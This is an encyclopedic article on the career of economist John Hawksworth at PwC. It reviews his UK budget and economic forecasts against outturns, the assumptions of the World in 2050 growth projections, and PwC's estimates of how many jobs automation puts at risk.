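# John Hawksworth: career and forecasts of PwC's former UK chief economist

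## Education, career at PwC and the UK Economic Outlook

John Hawksworth (born 1963) is a British economist who spent 34 years at the accounting and consulting firm PwC and its predecessor, and retired as PwC's UK chief economist in May 2020. He edited the *UK Economic Outlook*, the firm's regular report on the British economy, led PwC's projections of the world's largest economies to 2050, and co-wrote its estimates of how many jobs AI and robots could automate.

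A chief economist at such a firm publishes forecasts, advises clients and comments in the press, but does not set policy or trade on the forecasts. According to The Marketing Society's *Barret Kupelian*, a profile of a later holder of the post, the skill is in "translating economics to a business audience". The reports are free and help to keep possible clients aware of the firm. Hawksworth also did paid consultancy work for companies and public bodies, in Britain and abroad, over some thirty years.

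### Education and career

Hawksworth began studying economics at A-level in 1979. In a farewell interview, PwC's *Reflections on the UK economy with John Hawksworth* (2020), he recalled that the subject was then in some disarray. Inflation and unemployment were both high, and the usual response to unemployment, tax cuts or more public spending, fed inflation. Keynesians wanted to control prices by limiting wage rises, while monetarists, inspired by Milton Friedman, were becoming more influential with governments. He then took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and an MPhil in economics at Oxford, according to the World Economic Forum's *John Hawksworth*.

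By May 2020, Hawksworth had worked for PwC and its predecessors for 34 years, which means he joined in about 1986, the year he also became an International Master at chess. He came from the Coopers & Lybrand side of PwC, which was formed in 1998 when that firm merged with Price Waterhouse. In March 1998 he signed a letter to *The Independent*, *Tight money* (1998), as head of macroeconomics at Coopers & Lybrand. It is not certain which firm he first joined, because Coopers had merged with the British firm Deloitte Haskins & Sells in 1990 and his published profiles name neither as his first employer.

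In the letter, an early example of his style, Hawksworth disputed three points in the economist Gavyn Davies's commentary on the 1998 Budget. He supported two of his objections with figures, arguing that real short-term interest rates were already high, at about 4.5%, and that the Budget would raise the tax burden on companies by about £1bn a year. He also warned of a hard landing for the economy, which did not happen, and of a share price bubble, which burst about two years later.

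Hawksworth was still head of macroeconomics in May 2010. By 30 November he was signing articles as chief economist, though TheBusinessDesk.com's *PwC chief* had already used that title for him in January. The job may have changed little, since he published the same kinds of forecast before and after. In November 2011 Andrew Sentance joined PwC as senior economic adviser. Sentance had spent five years on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates, and was known for voting to raise them, as Accountancy Age's *Sentance takes PwC economic role* noted. Sentance stayed at PwC until 2018, according to NIESR's *Dr Andrew Sentance CBE*.

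Hawksworth's other subjects included housing, pensions, ageing populations and the growth of cities. In 1995 he wrote a report for the Chartered Institute of Housing on public borrowing rules and housing investment. In *Silence is not golden* (2006), an article on public sector pensions, he argued that other commentators' estimates of the state's unfunded pension promises, £700bn to £800bn, were a poor guide because the payments would fall due over 85 years. He preferred to look at yearly payments, which the Treasury expected to rise from 1.5% of GDP to about 2.2% by 2035.

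The total also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage actuaries use to convert future payments into a value today. Some commentators wanted to use the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, then about 1.2%, which makes the liability look much larger. Hawksworth argued for the economy's long-run growth rate, 2% to 2.5%, because the pensions will be funded from tax revenues that grow with GDP. In 2011 the Treasury adopted the same principle for setting public service pension contributions.

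He also wrote a lighter paper for PwC, *What can econometrics tell us about World Cup performance?* (2010), which regressed countries' total World Cup points on population, average income and the number of times each had hosted. Only hosting mattered, and the equation explained just 44% of the variation. He made Brazil favourite and expected South Africa, the hosts, to do much better than their ranking of 90th. Spain won, and South Africa became the first host to go out in the group stage.

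### Budget commentary under Gordon Brown

In the 2000s Hawksworth wrote about Budgets for *Tax Journal*. Gordon Brown, chancellor from 1997 to 2007, had committed to a "golden rule" that, on average over an economic cycle, taxes would cover day-to-day spending and the government would borrow only to invest. Hawksworth doubted that Brown could keep the rule without raising taxes.

In early 2003 PwC's economists forecast a deficit of about £30bn for 2003/04, against the Treasury's £24bn, and thought taxes might need to rise by £10bn by 2008, according to Accountancy Age's *PwC forecasts £10bn tax rise by 2008*. They expected slower growth than the Treasury did. They also expected company profits to recover slowly and yield less tax, especially in finance after the fall in share prices.

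Hawksworth called Brown's Budget of 9 April "distinctly 'Panglossian'", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. He wrote that the chancellor had dismissed the shortfalls in growth and revenue as blips that would correct themselves, and had even included a few small giveaways. He told The Independent that Brown would need another £10bn in tax, equal to 3p on the basic rate of income tax. This estimate was close to a consensus among outside economists. Robert Chote, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), put the figure at £11bn, according to *Critics sure Brown's sums don't add up* (Thornton, 2003).

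The Treasury's April 2003 borrowing forecast proved too low, as Hawksworth had predicted, and by more than he had expected. Brightmine's *Growth and borrowing on the rise* reports that in December the Treasury raised its deficit figure for the year by £10bn, to £37bn. Brown's expected margin on the golden rule over the whole cycle had fallen from £100bn in 2001 to £32bn in April 2003 and £4.5bn in December.

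The economy had grown roughly as Brown predicted in April, as Chote (2003) pointed out in *The PBR and the Public Finances*, so slow growth did not cause the overshoot. Low wage growth had reduced revenue by £3.5bn and extra spending, mainly on Iraq, had added another £2.5bn to the overshoot, while a recovery in share prices had brought in £0.5bn. Revenue did fall short, as Hawksworth had said it would, but more because of low wage growth than weak City profits.

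His tax forecast is harder to assess. The IFS (2004) also arrived at £10bn, as the sum Brown would need to begin the next cycle in 2006–07 with day-to-day spending in balance. No single Budget raised that much. In a later article, *PBR: Economic View*, Hawksworth counted net tax increases of about £2bn a year from 2007/08. Revenue also rose without any announcement, because tax thresholds rose with prices while earnings rose faster. The number of people paying higher-rate income tax rose from 2.1 million in 1996–97 to 3.3 million in 2003–04, and Chote expected it to pass 4 million by 2008–09.

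The Treasury also made the rule easier to meet in 2005 by moving the start of the cycle back to 1997, which brought earlier surpluses into the calculation. *One rule for us* (Wilcox, 2008) notes that the Treasury had abandoned the fiscal rules altogether by November 2008. So the gap Hawksworth identified was real, but Brown managed without the open £10bn tax rise that was supposed to close it.

Revisions to official data can make such forecasts hard to score. After the 2004 Budget, Hawksworth thought the Treasury's growth forecast for 2004 was achievable but warned that growth could slow in 2005. The first official estimates put 2005 growth below 2%, which seemed to confirm his warning, but statisticians later revised the figures and the slowdown disappeared.

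### How an issue of the UK Economic Outlook worked

PwC published the *UK Economic Outlook* about three times a year. Its layout hardly changed, with a summary followed by a review of recent data, the forecasts, and one or two long articles on particular subjects. The *UK Economic Outlook* (2019) has the same order of contents as the March 2015 issue, *UK Economic Outlook* (2015), which is the worked example here.

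PwC's forecasters built their main scenario, the path they thought most likely, from the components of national spending. For 2015 they expected consumer spending to grow by 2.6%, government consumption by 1.1% and fixed investment by 2.9%, which together gave domestic demand growth of 2.2%. They expected trade to add another 0.2 percentage points, bringing GDP growth to about 2.5% after rounding.

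PwC set out a better and a worse scenario alongside its main one. In the "strong recovery", the Eurozone and the world economy picked up quickly and British growth reached about 4% in 2016. In the "renewed slowdown", it fell to about 0.5% after shocks such as a Greek exit from the euro, a weaker China or further unrest in Ukraine and the Middle East. PwC also gave high and low paths for inflation. It assigned no probabilities to any of these. It called the alternatives plausible but less likely than the main scenario, and advised businesses to have contingency plans for them.

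The forecasters then broke down the national figure by sector and region. They expected construction growth to slow from 7.3% in 2014 to 1.1%, and business services and finance to grow by 3.5%. They expected London and the South East to lead, with other regions growing by 1.7% to 2.5%. The regional figures were the least certain in the report because the latest official regional data were for 2013, so even the 2014 figures were estimates. PwC warned that small differences between regions had no practical significance.

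The topics of the long articles varied with the news. In March 2015 one article covered the fall in oil prices, and another, by Hawksworth and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University, covered new kinds of digital jobs. The later articles on automation were also long articles of this kind. For the oil article, PwC modelled the British economy under three price paths. It estimated that employment in 2020 would be about 91,000 higher if oil settled at $50 a barrel than if it stayed at $108. In PwC's central case, where oil climbed back to $73 by 2020, the gain would be 37,000. Oil averaged around $55 over the next six years, nearer to the $50 case.

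In the years after the financial crisis, the *Outlook* tended to be too gloomy about growth and jobs. In 2009 PwC forecast growth of about 0.5% for 2010, according to MPA's *Modest economic recovery expected in 2010*, but the economy grew by about 2%. City AM's *PwC warns on house prices* reported that PwC also thought house prices might not return to their 2008 level until 2020. The average house price passed its old peak in 2014 in cash terms, but took far longer to do so after adjusting for inflation.

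Hawksworth's *Downside doubt on OBR data* (2010) assessed the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster set up that year. He called its forecast of a million extra jobs by 2015 achievable but challenging, with the risks on the downside. Employment in fact rose by about two million. He also correctly expected public borrowing to fall more slowly than the OBR forecast. The OBR had forecast a deficit of about £35bn for 2014/15, but by March 2015 PwC expected about £90bn.

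### The March 2015 forecast and what happened

The table compares PwC's main scenario of March 2015 with figures from the Office for National Statistics and the Bank of England.

| | PwC main scenario | Outturn |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2015 | 2.5% | about 2.2% |
| GDP growth, 2016 | 2.3% | about 2% |
| Consumer price inflation, 2015 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Consumer price inflation, 2016 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
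| Bank of England interest rate, end of 2017 | around 2% | 0.5% |
| Bank of England interest rate, 2020 | around 3.5–4% | 0.1% from March |

The growth forecasts were good. Both were a little high, but official estimates for these years have since been revised by several tenths of a point, so the errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the data. They were also similar to other forecasts. The independent forecasters whom the Treasury surveyed in February 2015 predicted 2.6% and 2.3% on average, and the OBR predicted 2.4% and 2.2%.

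PwC's inflation forecast for 2016 was too high, mainly because of oil. PwC had assumed that the oil price would rise gradually from its early 2015 level, but it fell again, to below $30 a barrel in January 2016. A strong pound also made other imports cheaper. Inflation for the year was closer to PwC's low path, which was just above zero, than to its main scenario. PwC had also expected inflation to be close to the Bank of England's 2% target by the end of 2016. It nearly was, at 1.6% in December, but partly because the pound had fallen after the vote to leave the European Union, which made imports more expensive.

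PwC's serious error was in forecasting interest rates. It expected the first rise in late 2015 or early 2016, followed by gradual increases. With inflation near zero, the MPC had little reason to raise rates, and after the referendum it cut the rate from 0.5% to 0.25%. The rate then rose no higher than 0.75% before the pandemic, when the Bank cut it to 0.1%.

Brexit and Covid explain some of this, and a forecast made in 2015 could not fairly have been expected to anticipate Covid. But the rate was already far below PwC's path at the end of 2017, when the economy was growing at a reasonable pace. The forecast's weak point was the level it expected rates to reach. PwC described 3.5–4% as "a more normal level", which assumed that rates would return most of the way to where they had been before 2008. Investors did not expect this. Ten-year government bonds yielded less than 2% in March 2015,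 which makes little sense if short-term rates are heading for 4% within five years. PwC had also named weak productivity as one of the biggest uncertainties in the recovery. Productivity stayed weak, which held back pay and the inflation that might have forced the MPC to raise rates. The report gave alternative scenarios for growth and inflation but only one path for interest rates.

The error mattered to readers because PwC had based practical advice on the forecast. It told businesses and households to start preparing for higher rates, and suggested that borrowers might gain from locking in funding for long-term investments. A household that took a five-year fixed mortgage on that advice turned out not to need the protection against rate rises, while a company that borrowed for ten years or more did better. The Bank's rate eventually reached 3.5% in December 2022, after a surge in inflation.

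Later forecasts were more accurate. In November 2018, during the Brexit negotiations, PwC's *UK Economic Outlook* (2018) forecast growth of 1.6% and inflation of 2.2% for 2019. Actual growth was about 1.5% and inflation was 1.8%.

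## The World in 2050 projections, 2006 to 2017

In *The World in 2050*, Hawksworth (2006) looked 45 years ahead, much further than in his UK forecasts, which covered about five years at most. He asked how big the main emerging economies would become and how the mostly rich countries of the OECD could compete with them.

Goldman Sachs had published a similar projection in 2003 for Brazil, Russia, India and China (the BRICs). Hawksworth used much the same kind of model but added education, and he covered 17 economies that produced about three-quarters of world output. The ten advanced economies were the G7 (the US, Japan, Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Canada) plus Spain, Australia and South Korea. The other seven, which he called the E7, were the largest emerging economies (China, India, Brazil, Russia, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey).

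His main finding was that the E7 could be between 25% and 75% larger than the G7 by 2050. Both figures use the same growth projections for each country but differ in how output is converted into dollars.

### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

The simplest way to compare the sizes of economies is to use market exchange rates, but these understate how much a poor country produces. Hawksworth gave the example of a haircut that costs $20 in New York and less than $1 in Beijing. Haircuts can't be traded between countries, so competition does not bring the two prices together. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by using the exchange rate at which a typical basket of goods and services would cost the same in both countries. In 2005 China's economy was 18% of the size of the American one at market rates and 76% at PPP. India's was 6% at market rates and 30% at PPP.

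Hawksworth recommended using purchasing power parity (PPP) to compare living standards or project physical quantities such as China's energy demand. But a company that wants to know what its sales in China would be worth in dollars needs market exchange rates.

Over 45 years the two measures move closer together. As a country's export industries become more productive, they pay higher wages, and wages and prices in local services such as barbers' shops rise too. Economists call this the Balassa-Samuelson effect. Hawksworth assumed that if an emerging economy's productivity grew 1% faster than America's, its real exchange rate would rise by 1%, until it reached the PPP rate. On this assumption Russia, Turkey and Indonesia would be at or near PPP by 2050, while China, India and Brazil would still be well short of it, which is why the E7's lead over the G7 is only 25% at market rates.

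The lower figure is also much less robust. When Hawksworth halved the assumed response of exchange rates to productivity, the E7 went from 25% larger than the G7 at market rates to 17% smaller, while the PPP result did not change. Later editions concentrated on PPP for this reason.

### How the growth model works

The model descends from the work of the American economist Robert Solow in the 1950s. Hawksworth set it out in a technical annex, with this equation at its centre:

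Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is GDP, K is the stock of physical capital (buildings, machines, roads) and L is labour, adjusted for its quality. A is total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labour. The exponent a is capital's share of national income, which he set at one third for every country. GDP growth is roughly the growth of A, plus a third of the growth of K, plus two-thirds of the growth of L.

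He projected each part separately:

- **Labour force.** He used United Nations projections of the population aged 15 to 59 and assumed that the share of them in work would not change.
- **Education.** He projected average years of schooling from trends over the previous 5 to 20 years. Each of the first four years of schooling raises the quality of labour by 13.4%, each of the next four by 10.1%, and each later year by 6.8%.
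- **Capital.** Each year's stock is last year's, less 5% for depreciation, plus new investment. He assumed that China's investment would fall from 36% of GDP to 25% by 2025, because very high investment brings diminishing returns.
- **Technology.** The US sets the frontier, with output per worker growing by 2% a year. Other countries close part of their productivity gap with the US every year. The long-run rate for the E7 is 1.5% of the gap. China and Russia start at that rate, but Mexico and Turkey close only 1% a year up to 2020, and India, Brazil and Indonesia only 0.5%, because he judged their institutions less ready.

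As an example, the table below breaks down Hawksworth's projection that India's economy would grow by an average of 5.2% a year from 2005 to 2050. He published the inputs for capital, but not the starting productivity gap or the yearly rise in schooling, so the education and technology rows are illustrative estimates chosen to fit his total.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Percentage points a year |
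|---|---|---|
| Capital | Investment of 22% of GDP, divided by a capital stock of about 2.15 times GDP, is 10.2%. Less 5% depreciation, that is 5.2%. One third of this: | 1.7 |
| Labour force | Growth of about 0.9% a year, times two-thirds | 0.6 |
| Education | One more year of schooling per decade, worth about 1% a year, times two-thirds | 0.7 |
| Technology: US frontier | 2% growth in US output per worker, times two-thirds (capital supplies the other third) | 1.3 |
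| Technology: catching up | The remainder | 0.9 |
| Total | | 5.2 |

Capital and GDP both grow by 5.2% a year in this projection, so India can sustain its growth without ever-higher investment, though it does need to keep catching up. When Hawksworth cut every E7 country's catch-up rate by half a percentage point, India did not catch up at all until 2020, and its projected GDP in 2050 was 23% smaller at PPP, equivalent to losing about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. Lowering capital's share of income from a third to 30% made almost no difference to India. The results therefore depend most on the catch-up rate, which he set partly by judgement.

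Only the US's performance affects other countries in the model, so a slump in China would not hurt Brazil. The model also leaves out recessions, wars, revolutions and sudden leaps in technology.

### The 2006 results

In these projections, India and Indonesia would grow fastest, at 5.2% and 4.8% a year. China would grow by 3.9% a year, because its workforce would shrink and its investment would fall. Even so, by 2050 China's economy would be 43% larger than America's at PPP, and India's would be the same size as America's. Russia, with the steepest fall in working-age population, would grow by only 2.7% a year.

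Hawksworth projected that in 2050 average income at purchasing power parity (PPP) would still be only a quarter of the American level in India and about 40% of it in China.

Hawksworth's second question was how the OECD could compete. He thought that countries do not compete in the way companies do, since each gains by specialising in what it does relatively best. In his view, growth in the E7 would therefore make the G7 richer in absolute terms even as its share of world output fell. He told FinanceAsia in *Who is going to rule the world in 2050?* that he wanted to "get the message across that there are more opportunities than threats".

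He expected many losers, including low-skilled workers and manufacturers of mass-market goods, but also professionals whose rivals were equally qualified graduates "on the end of an internet connection in Beijing or Chennai". He advised governments to spend on education, retraining and in-work tax credits, and to avoid protectionism and open-ended subsidies for declining industries.

PwC followed the report in 2006 and 2007 with offshoots on carbon emissions, cities and banking.

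### The later editions

PwC updated the projections in March 2008 and January 2011. In 2011 it added Argentina, South Africa and Saudi Arabia, so that the projections covered all of the G20's member countries, as well as Vietnam and Nigeria. PwC's *World in 2050* (2013), which Hawksworth wrote with his colleague Danny Chan, added Poland and Malaysia, bringing the total to 24 countries.

By then the financial crisis had narrowed the gap between the two groups. Hawksworth said in a report carried by Exporter Today that it had hit the G7 "much harder than the E7 in the short term". The E7 had grown from about three-quarters of the G7's size at PPP in 2005 to just over 80% in 2011, and PwC expected it to overtake the G7 by 2017. The crisis affected the expected date of the crossover, but the projection for 2050 was the same as in 2006, with the E7 about 75% larger.

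PwC's *The World in 2050* (2015), again by Hawksworth and Chan, added Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, Iran, the Netherlands, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand to its projections, bringing the total to 32 economies that produced about 84% of world output. PwC projected that the world economy would grow just over 3% a year to 2050, doubling in size by 2037, and that the E7 would end up about twice as large as the G7 at PPP.

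In the 2015 edition, the E7 had already overtaken the G7 in 2014, three years earlier than previously projected. Most of the change came from new price surveys, which showed that goods and services in poorer countries were cheaper than statisticians had thought, so their economies were larger at PPP. Indonesia's economy rose from $1.1 trillion in the 2013 edition's figures for 2011 to $2.6 trillion in the 2015 edition's figures for 2014, an increase too large to come from growth alone. The larger starting point helped lift Indonesia from eighth to fourth in the 2050 ranking.

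PwC's *The Long View* (2017), by Hawksworth, Hannah Audino and Rob Clarry, kept the same 32 countries but lowered the world's projected growth to about 2.6% a year. This was mainly because PwC now expected US output per worker to grow by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which slowed the advance of the technological frontier for every country. The American economist Robert Gordon had argued for some years that innovation and education would contribute less to US growth than before. PwC had disagreed with him in 2013, pointing to likely advances in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but in 2017 it cited his work in support of the lower figure.

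The table shows how the projected ranking for 2050, by GDP at PPP, changed over three editions.

| Rank in 2050 | 2013 edition | 2015 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | China | China |
| 2 | US | India | India |
| 3 | India | US | US |
| 4 | Brazil | Indonesia | Indonesia |
| 5 | Japan | Brazil | Brazil |
| 6 | Russia | Mexico | Russia |
| 7 | Mexico | Japan | Mexico |
| 8 | Indonesia | Russia | Japan |
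| 9 | Germany | Nigeria | Germany |
| 10 | France | Germany | UK |
| 11 | UK | UK | Turkey |

In *The long view*, the web summary of the 2017 edition, PwC warned that the UK "could be down to 10th place by 2050". That was one place below its 2016 rank but one place above the projection in each of the two previous editions. PwC expected Brexit to slow the economy until 2020, and Britain's relatively young population and flexible economy to support growth after that. It projected average growth of 1.9% a year over the whole period, the fastest in the G7, provided Britain stayed open to skilled migrants and built up trade with emerging economies.

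The top three places are fairly stable, and in the 2017 projections the US economy, in third place, is more than three times the size of Indonesia's, in fourth. The lower places are much less reliable. Nigeria was thirteenth in 2013, ninth in 2015 and fourteenth in 2017. PwC cut its projected growth from 5.4% a year to 4.2% between the 2015 and 2017 editions, mainly because the oil price fell. That is a large change to make to a 34-year projection after two bad years, particularly with a model designed to exclude short-term fluctuations.

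Slower growth at the frontier should have reduced India's growth, as it did China's and Indonesia's, but India's stayed at 4.9% a year. PwC must have raised other inputs to offset the slowdown, including long-run investment, which went from just under 24% of GDP to 25%. Because PwC cut its growth projection for the US but not for India, the year in which India would overtake the US moved from 2049 to 2040.

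### Does fast growth last?

The main objection to projections of this kind came from the Harvard economists Lant Pritchett and Larry Summers in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014). They found that a country's growth in one decade poorly predicts its growth in the next. Very fast growth has usually ended in a sharp slowdown to near the world average of about 2% a year per person. Anyone who expects China and India to keep growing quickly for decades is therefore assuming that they will be exceptions.

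PwC cited the paper in 2015 and said its own projections were consistent with it because they also showed growth slowing over time. This is a reasonable reply for China. PwC projected that China would grow by 6.3% a year up to 2020 but by an average of only 3.4% a year to 2050, as the workforce aged and investment fell from 36% of GDP to about 20%. The 2017 edition projected that China's growth would fall to around 2% in the 2040s.

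The reply is weaker for India, because the 2017 edition projects that its income per person will grow by 4.1% a year for 34 years, twice the world average. If income per person in both countries grew by only 2% a year from 2016, China's economy would reach about $40 trillion at PPP in 2050 instead of PwC's $58 trillion. It would still rank first, ahead of the $34 trillion projected for the US. India's economy would reach about $22 trillion instead of $44 trillion, leaving it well behind the US and no longer in second place.

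Hawksworth expected India to grow faster than the average because poor countries can copy technology that rich ones had to invent. PwC tested this idea in 2017 on 114 emerging and developing economies. Countries that were poorer in 2000 grew faster up to 2015, after allowing for investment, schooling, government debt and commodity exports. Starting income and these four factors together explained about 40% of the differences in growth. The result supports the idea of catching up, but it comes from a single, unusually good period for emerging economies, which PwC itself called a "golden era", so it cannot show that such growth lasts.

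PwC also tested less favourable assumptions. In the harshest of its 2017 scenarios, US productivity growth falls by half a percentage point, countries catch up at half the speed and investment drops by a quarter. The world economy is then 22% smaller in 2050 than in the main projection, and India overtakes the US eight years later than in that projection. The E7 still grows by 2.4% a year, against 1% for the G7, so the shift towards emerging economies is robust within the model. But every scenario has countries catching up smoothly, if more slowly, and none includes a large economy that stops catching up for twenty years, the kind of outcome Pritchett and Summers had in mind.

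PwC also replied by stressing institutions, such as courts, regulators and honest government. In 2015 it argued, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that countries rarely become rich while a small elite controls the economy. It scored 42 countries on 20 indicators and found that emerging economies' political, legal and regulatory institutions had not improved on average since 2000.

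This finding is hard to reconcile with the projections in the same report. PwC assumed that India, Indonesia and Brazil would catch up faster in later decades because their institutions would improve, but its own index gave little reason to expect that. Adam Smith of the advertising group GroupM, whom PwC interviewed for the report, detected an optimistic assumption that "all will find the path to Washington Consensus righteousness", meaning the free-market reforms that the IMF and World Bank used to recommend.

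In 2013 PwC described the figures as potential GDP if governments follow broadly growth-friendly policies, "rather than unconditional predictions of what will actually happen". It also assumed there would be no catastrophes such as nuclear war, and told readers to trust the broad trends more than the exact numbers. Read this way, the projections show how large each economy could become if it kept investing, educating its people and adopting foreign technology.

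Headlines can easily leave out the condition that governments follow the right policies. In 2006, FinanceAsia wrote that PwC "predicts" the E7 "will dominate the global economy". The condition also makes the figures hard to prove wrong, because PwC can blame a country's policies if it falls short. The projections would have been easier to test, and more useful to a company choosing where to invest, if PwC had also estimated how likely each country was to meet the condition.

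## How the PwC team came to study automation, 2015 to 2018

Hawksworth came to study automation through *New job creation in the UK* (PwC, 2015), an article he wrote with Carl Benedikt Frey about new kinds of jobs. They estimated that about 6% of British workers in 2014 held types of job that had not existed in 1990. The share had already reached 5.5% in 2004.

They started from the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles. They compared successive editions, excluded titles that were only relabelled, and counted 948 that had appeared between 1990 and 2010. For each occupation they calculated the share of titles that were new (71% for computer support specialists, for example). They then applied these shares to the number of British people in the matching occupation.

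Frey and Hawksworth concluded that digital technology was creating fewer jobs than earlier generations of computers had. IBM employed around 430,000 people in 2013, and Facebook 7,185. But their evidence for a slowdown in Britain is weak. They used the same shares of new job titles for every year from 2004 to 2014, so their total could rise only if employment shifted towards occupations with many new titles. It missed new kinds of work within an occupation and every title that appeared after 2010.

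### From new jobs to lost jobs

Frey had also published, with Michael Osborne in 2013, the best-known estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. The 2015 article mentioned that work only in passing. A year later, PwC's *Which industries will drive future jobs growth in the UK?* (2016) projected about 3 million more British jobs by 2025 and listed smart machines last among four risks to that forecast. In March 2017 Hawksworth and Richard Berriman, a machine learning specialist at PwC, published a long article on automation, *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), in PwC's *UK Economic Outlook*.

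The 2015 research had found that new types of job made up only 6% of employment after more than twenty years, so the team argued that such jobs could not replace anything close to the 30% that the 2017 article put at high risk. PwC guessed that 5% or more of jobs in the 2030s might be new kinds of work related to AI and robotics. It expected most replacement jobs to be familiar ones in services such as healthcare, because automation would raise incomes and people would spend the extra money.

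### The 2017 estimate

Two earlier studies had given very different answers. In one, by Frey and Osborne, machine learning experts labelled a sample of occupations as automatable or not, and an algorithm used those labels to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Jobs with a probability of 70% or more were classed as high risk, a group that included 47% of American jobs and about 35% of British ones.

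In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that two people with the same job title may do quite different work. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that records the tasks individual workers do. They estimated that 9% of jobs in the US and 10% in the UK were at high risk of automation.

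Berriman and Hawksworth found such a large gap surprising because both studies started from the same expert labels. They reran the OECD paper's method on the same data and reproduced its results. Then they gave the model more information about each worker and job. As its predictions improved, more jobs moved above the 70% line. PwC concluded that the OECD paper's low figure was "an artefact of their predictive model".

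Suppose, for example, that half of all jobs are certain to go and half are perfectly safe. A model that can't tell them apart will give every job a 50% risk, so none will reach the 70% threshold for high risk. A better model will separate the two groups and put half the jobs at high risk. A weak model therefore understates the number of jobs at the extremes, even if it gets the average right.

Berriman and Hawksworth built a stronger model and estimated that 30% of UK jobs, or about 10.4 million, were potentially at high risk of automation. Their estimates for other countries were 38% for the US, 35% for Germany and 21% for Japan.

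The PwC team's criticism of the OECD paper is convincing, but it does not show that their own figures are right. Their model was trained to predict Frey and Osborne's scores, so better predictions would bring its results closer to the 2013 study whether or not the experts had judged correctly what machines could do. The OECD still disagreed with PwC in April 2018, when it put about 10% of American jobs and 12% of British ones at high risk, according to BBC News' *AI will create as many jobs as it displaces*, though it expected many more workers to see their tasks change significantly.

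Education made the biggest difference to a worker's estimated risk of automation. In Britain, PwC put 46% of jobs at high risk among people with GCSEs or less, 36% among those with mid-level qualifications and 12% among graduates. Education also explained much of the variation between industries. Workers in retail and in health and social care do a broadly similar mix of tasks, but PwC put 44% of retail and wholesale jobs at high risk and only 17% of those in health and social care, where workers were more than twice as likely to have a degree. A worker's education indicates whether they could retrain more directly than it indicates whether a machine could do their job.

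It also accounted for some of the gaps between countries. The model put 61% of American jobs in finance and insurance at high risk, compared with 32% of British ones. PwC thought this was because Britain has more highly educated staff in international finance, while more Americans in the industry do routine work for retail customers.

### Three waves of automation

In February 2018, PwC's *Will robots really steal our jobs?*, by Hawksworth, Berriman and Saloni Goel, extended the analysis to 29 countries and more than 200,000 workers. The share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 22% in Finland and South Korea to 44% in Slovakia, where many people work in manufacturing. The UK's share stayed at 30% and the US's at 38%, while Germany's rose to 37% and Japan's to 24%.

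The team added timing to its analysis by dividing automation into three overlapping waves. The table gives the median cumulative share of jobs at high risk across the 29 countries by the end of each wave. The figures come from *Education and retraining critical to help workers adjust to future waves* (2018), PwC's press release for the report.

| Wave | Main kinds of work | All jobs | Women | Men |
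|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to the early 2020s | Simple calculations, analysis of structured data | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Augmentation, to the late 2020s | Filling in forms, exchanging information, moving goods in warehouses | 19% | 23% | 16% |
| Autonomy, to the mid-2030s | Manual work, driving, solving problems in changing surroundings | 30% | 26% | 34% |

Women face more risk than men at first because more of them do clerical work. PwC put 10% of clerical jobs at high risk in the first wave and 49% in the second. Men face more risk in the third wave, when driverless vehicles and more capable robots arrive. The British figures for the three waves were 2%, 20% and 30%.

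The team got these dates by varying the estimated automation rates for tasks and occupations across a range of scenarios, and using PwC's model of AI's effect on the economy to spread the results over 2018 to 2037. PwC warned readers not to treat the results as precise estimates for particular years. The percentages describe what would be technically possible, not how many people would lose their jobs. Hawksworth stressed in the press release that a job might be automatable in theory without automation being "economically or politically viable in practice".

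### The 2018 estimate of the net effect

By July 2018, PwC had published three years of work on new jobs and threatened ones, but it had not estimated the net effect for Britain. Hawksworth and his colleague Yuval Fertig did so that month in PwC's *What will be the net impact of AI and related technologies* (2018). They compared the displacement effect, existing jobs lost because machines take over the work, with the income effect, jobs added because cheaper and better products raise real incomes and spending.

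To estimate displacement, they multiplied the 30% of jobs at high risk by two-thirds to allow for economic, legal and organisational barriers. That gave 20%, or about 7.0 million jobs, by 2037.

They calculated the income effect in three steps:

- PwC had estimated in 2017 that AI could contribute around 10% of British GDP by 2030. If the economy grows by about 28% in that time, a tenth of its final size is nearly 13 percentage points, or a little under half of the growth. PwC's figure was 46%.
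- Hawksworth and Fertig expected the economy to grow by 1.93% a year up to 2037. AI's 46% share of that is about 0.9% a year.
- Growth of 0.9% a year for 20 years comes to about 20%. They assumed that jobs would grow by the same percentage as output, which gave 7.2 million new jobs.

The net gain was about 0.2 million jobs. The balance varied widely between industries, as these PwC examples show. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

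| Industry | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social work | 34% | 12% | +22% |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 33% | 18% | +16% |
| Education | 12% | 5% | +6% |
| Wholesale and retail | 26% | 28% | −3% |
| Transport and storage | 17% | 38% | −22% |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 30% | −25% |
| All industries | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The gain in health depends on the industry's output continuing to grow at its past rate of 3.2% a year. Hawksworth and Fertig assumed that several other fast-growing industries would grow more slowly than in the past, but not this one. Yet in 2016 PwC had expected hiring in health and education to slow, because the pace since 1997 seemed "financially unsustainable in the long run". Much of the money for extra nurses and carers in Britain has to come from taxes, so higher private incomes do not automatically create these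 jobs.

### Do jobs grow as fast as output?

The assumption that jobs grow in line with output looks wrong at first sight. The number of British jobs grew by 0.9% a year from 1997 to 2015, according to PwC, while GDP grew by about 2% a year, based on the annual figures in PwC's *Highlights and key messages for business and public policy* (2018). Jobs grew less than half as fast as output because each worker produced more.

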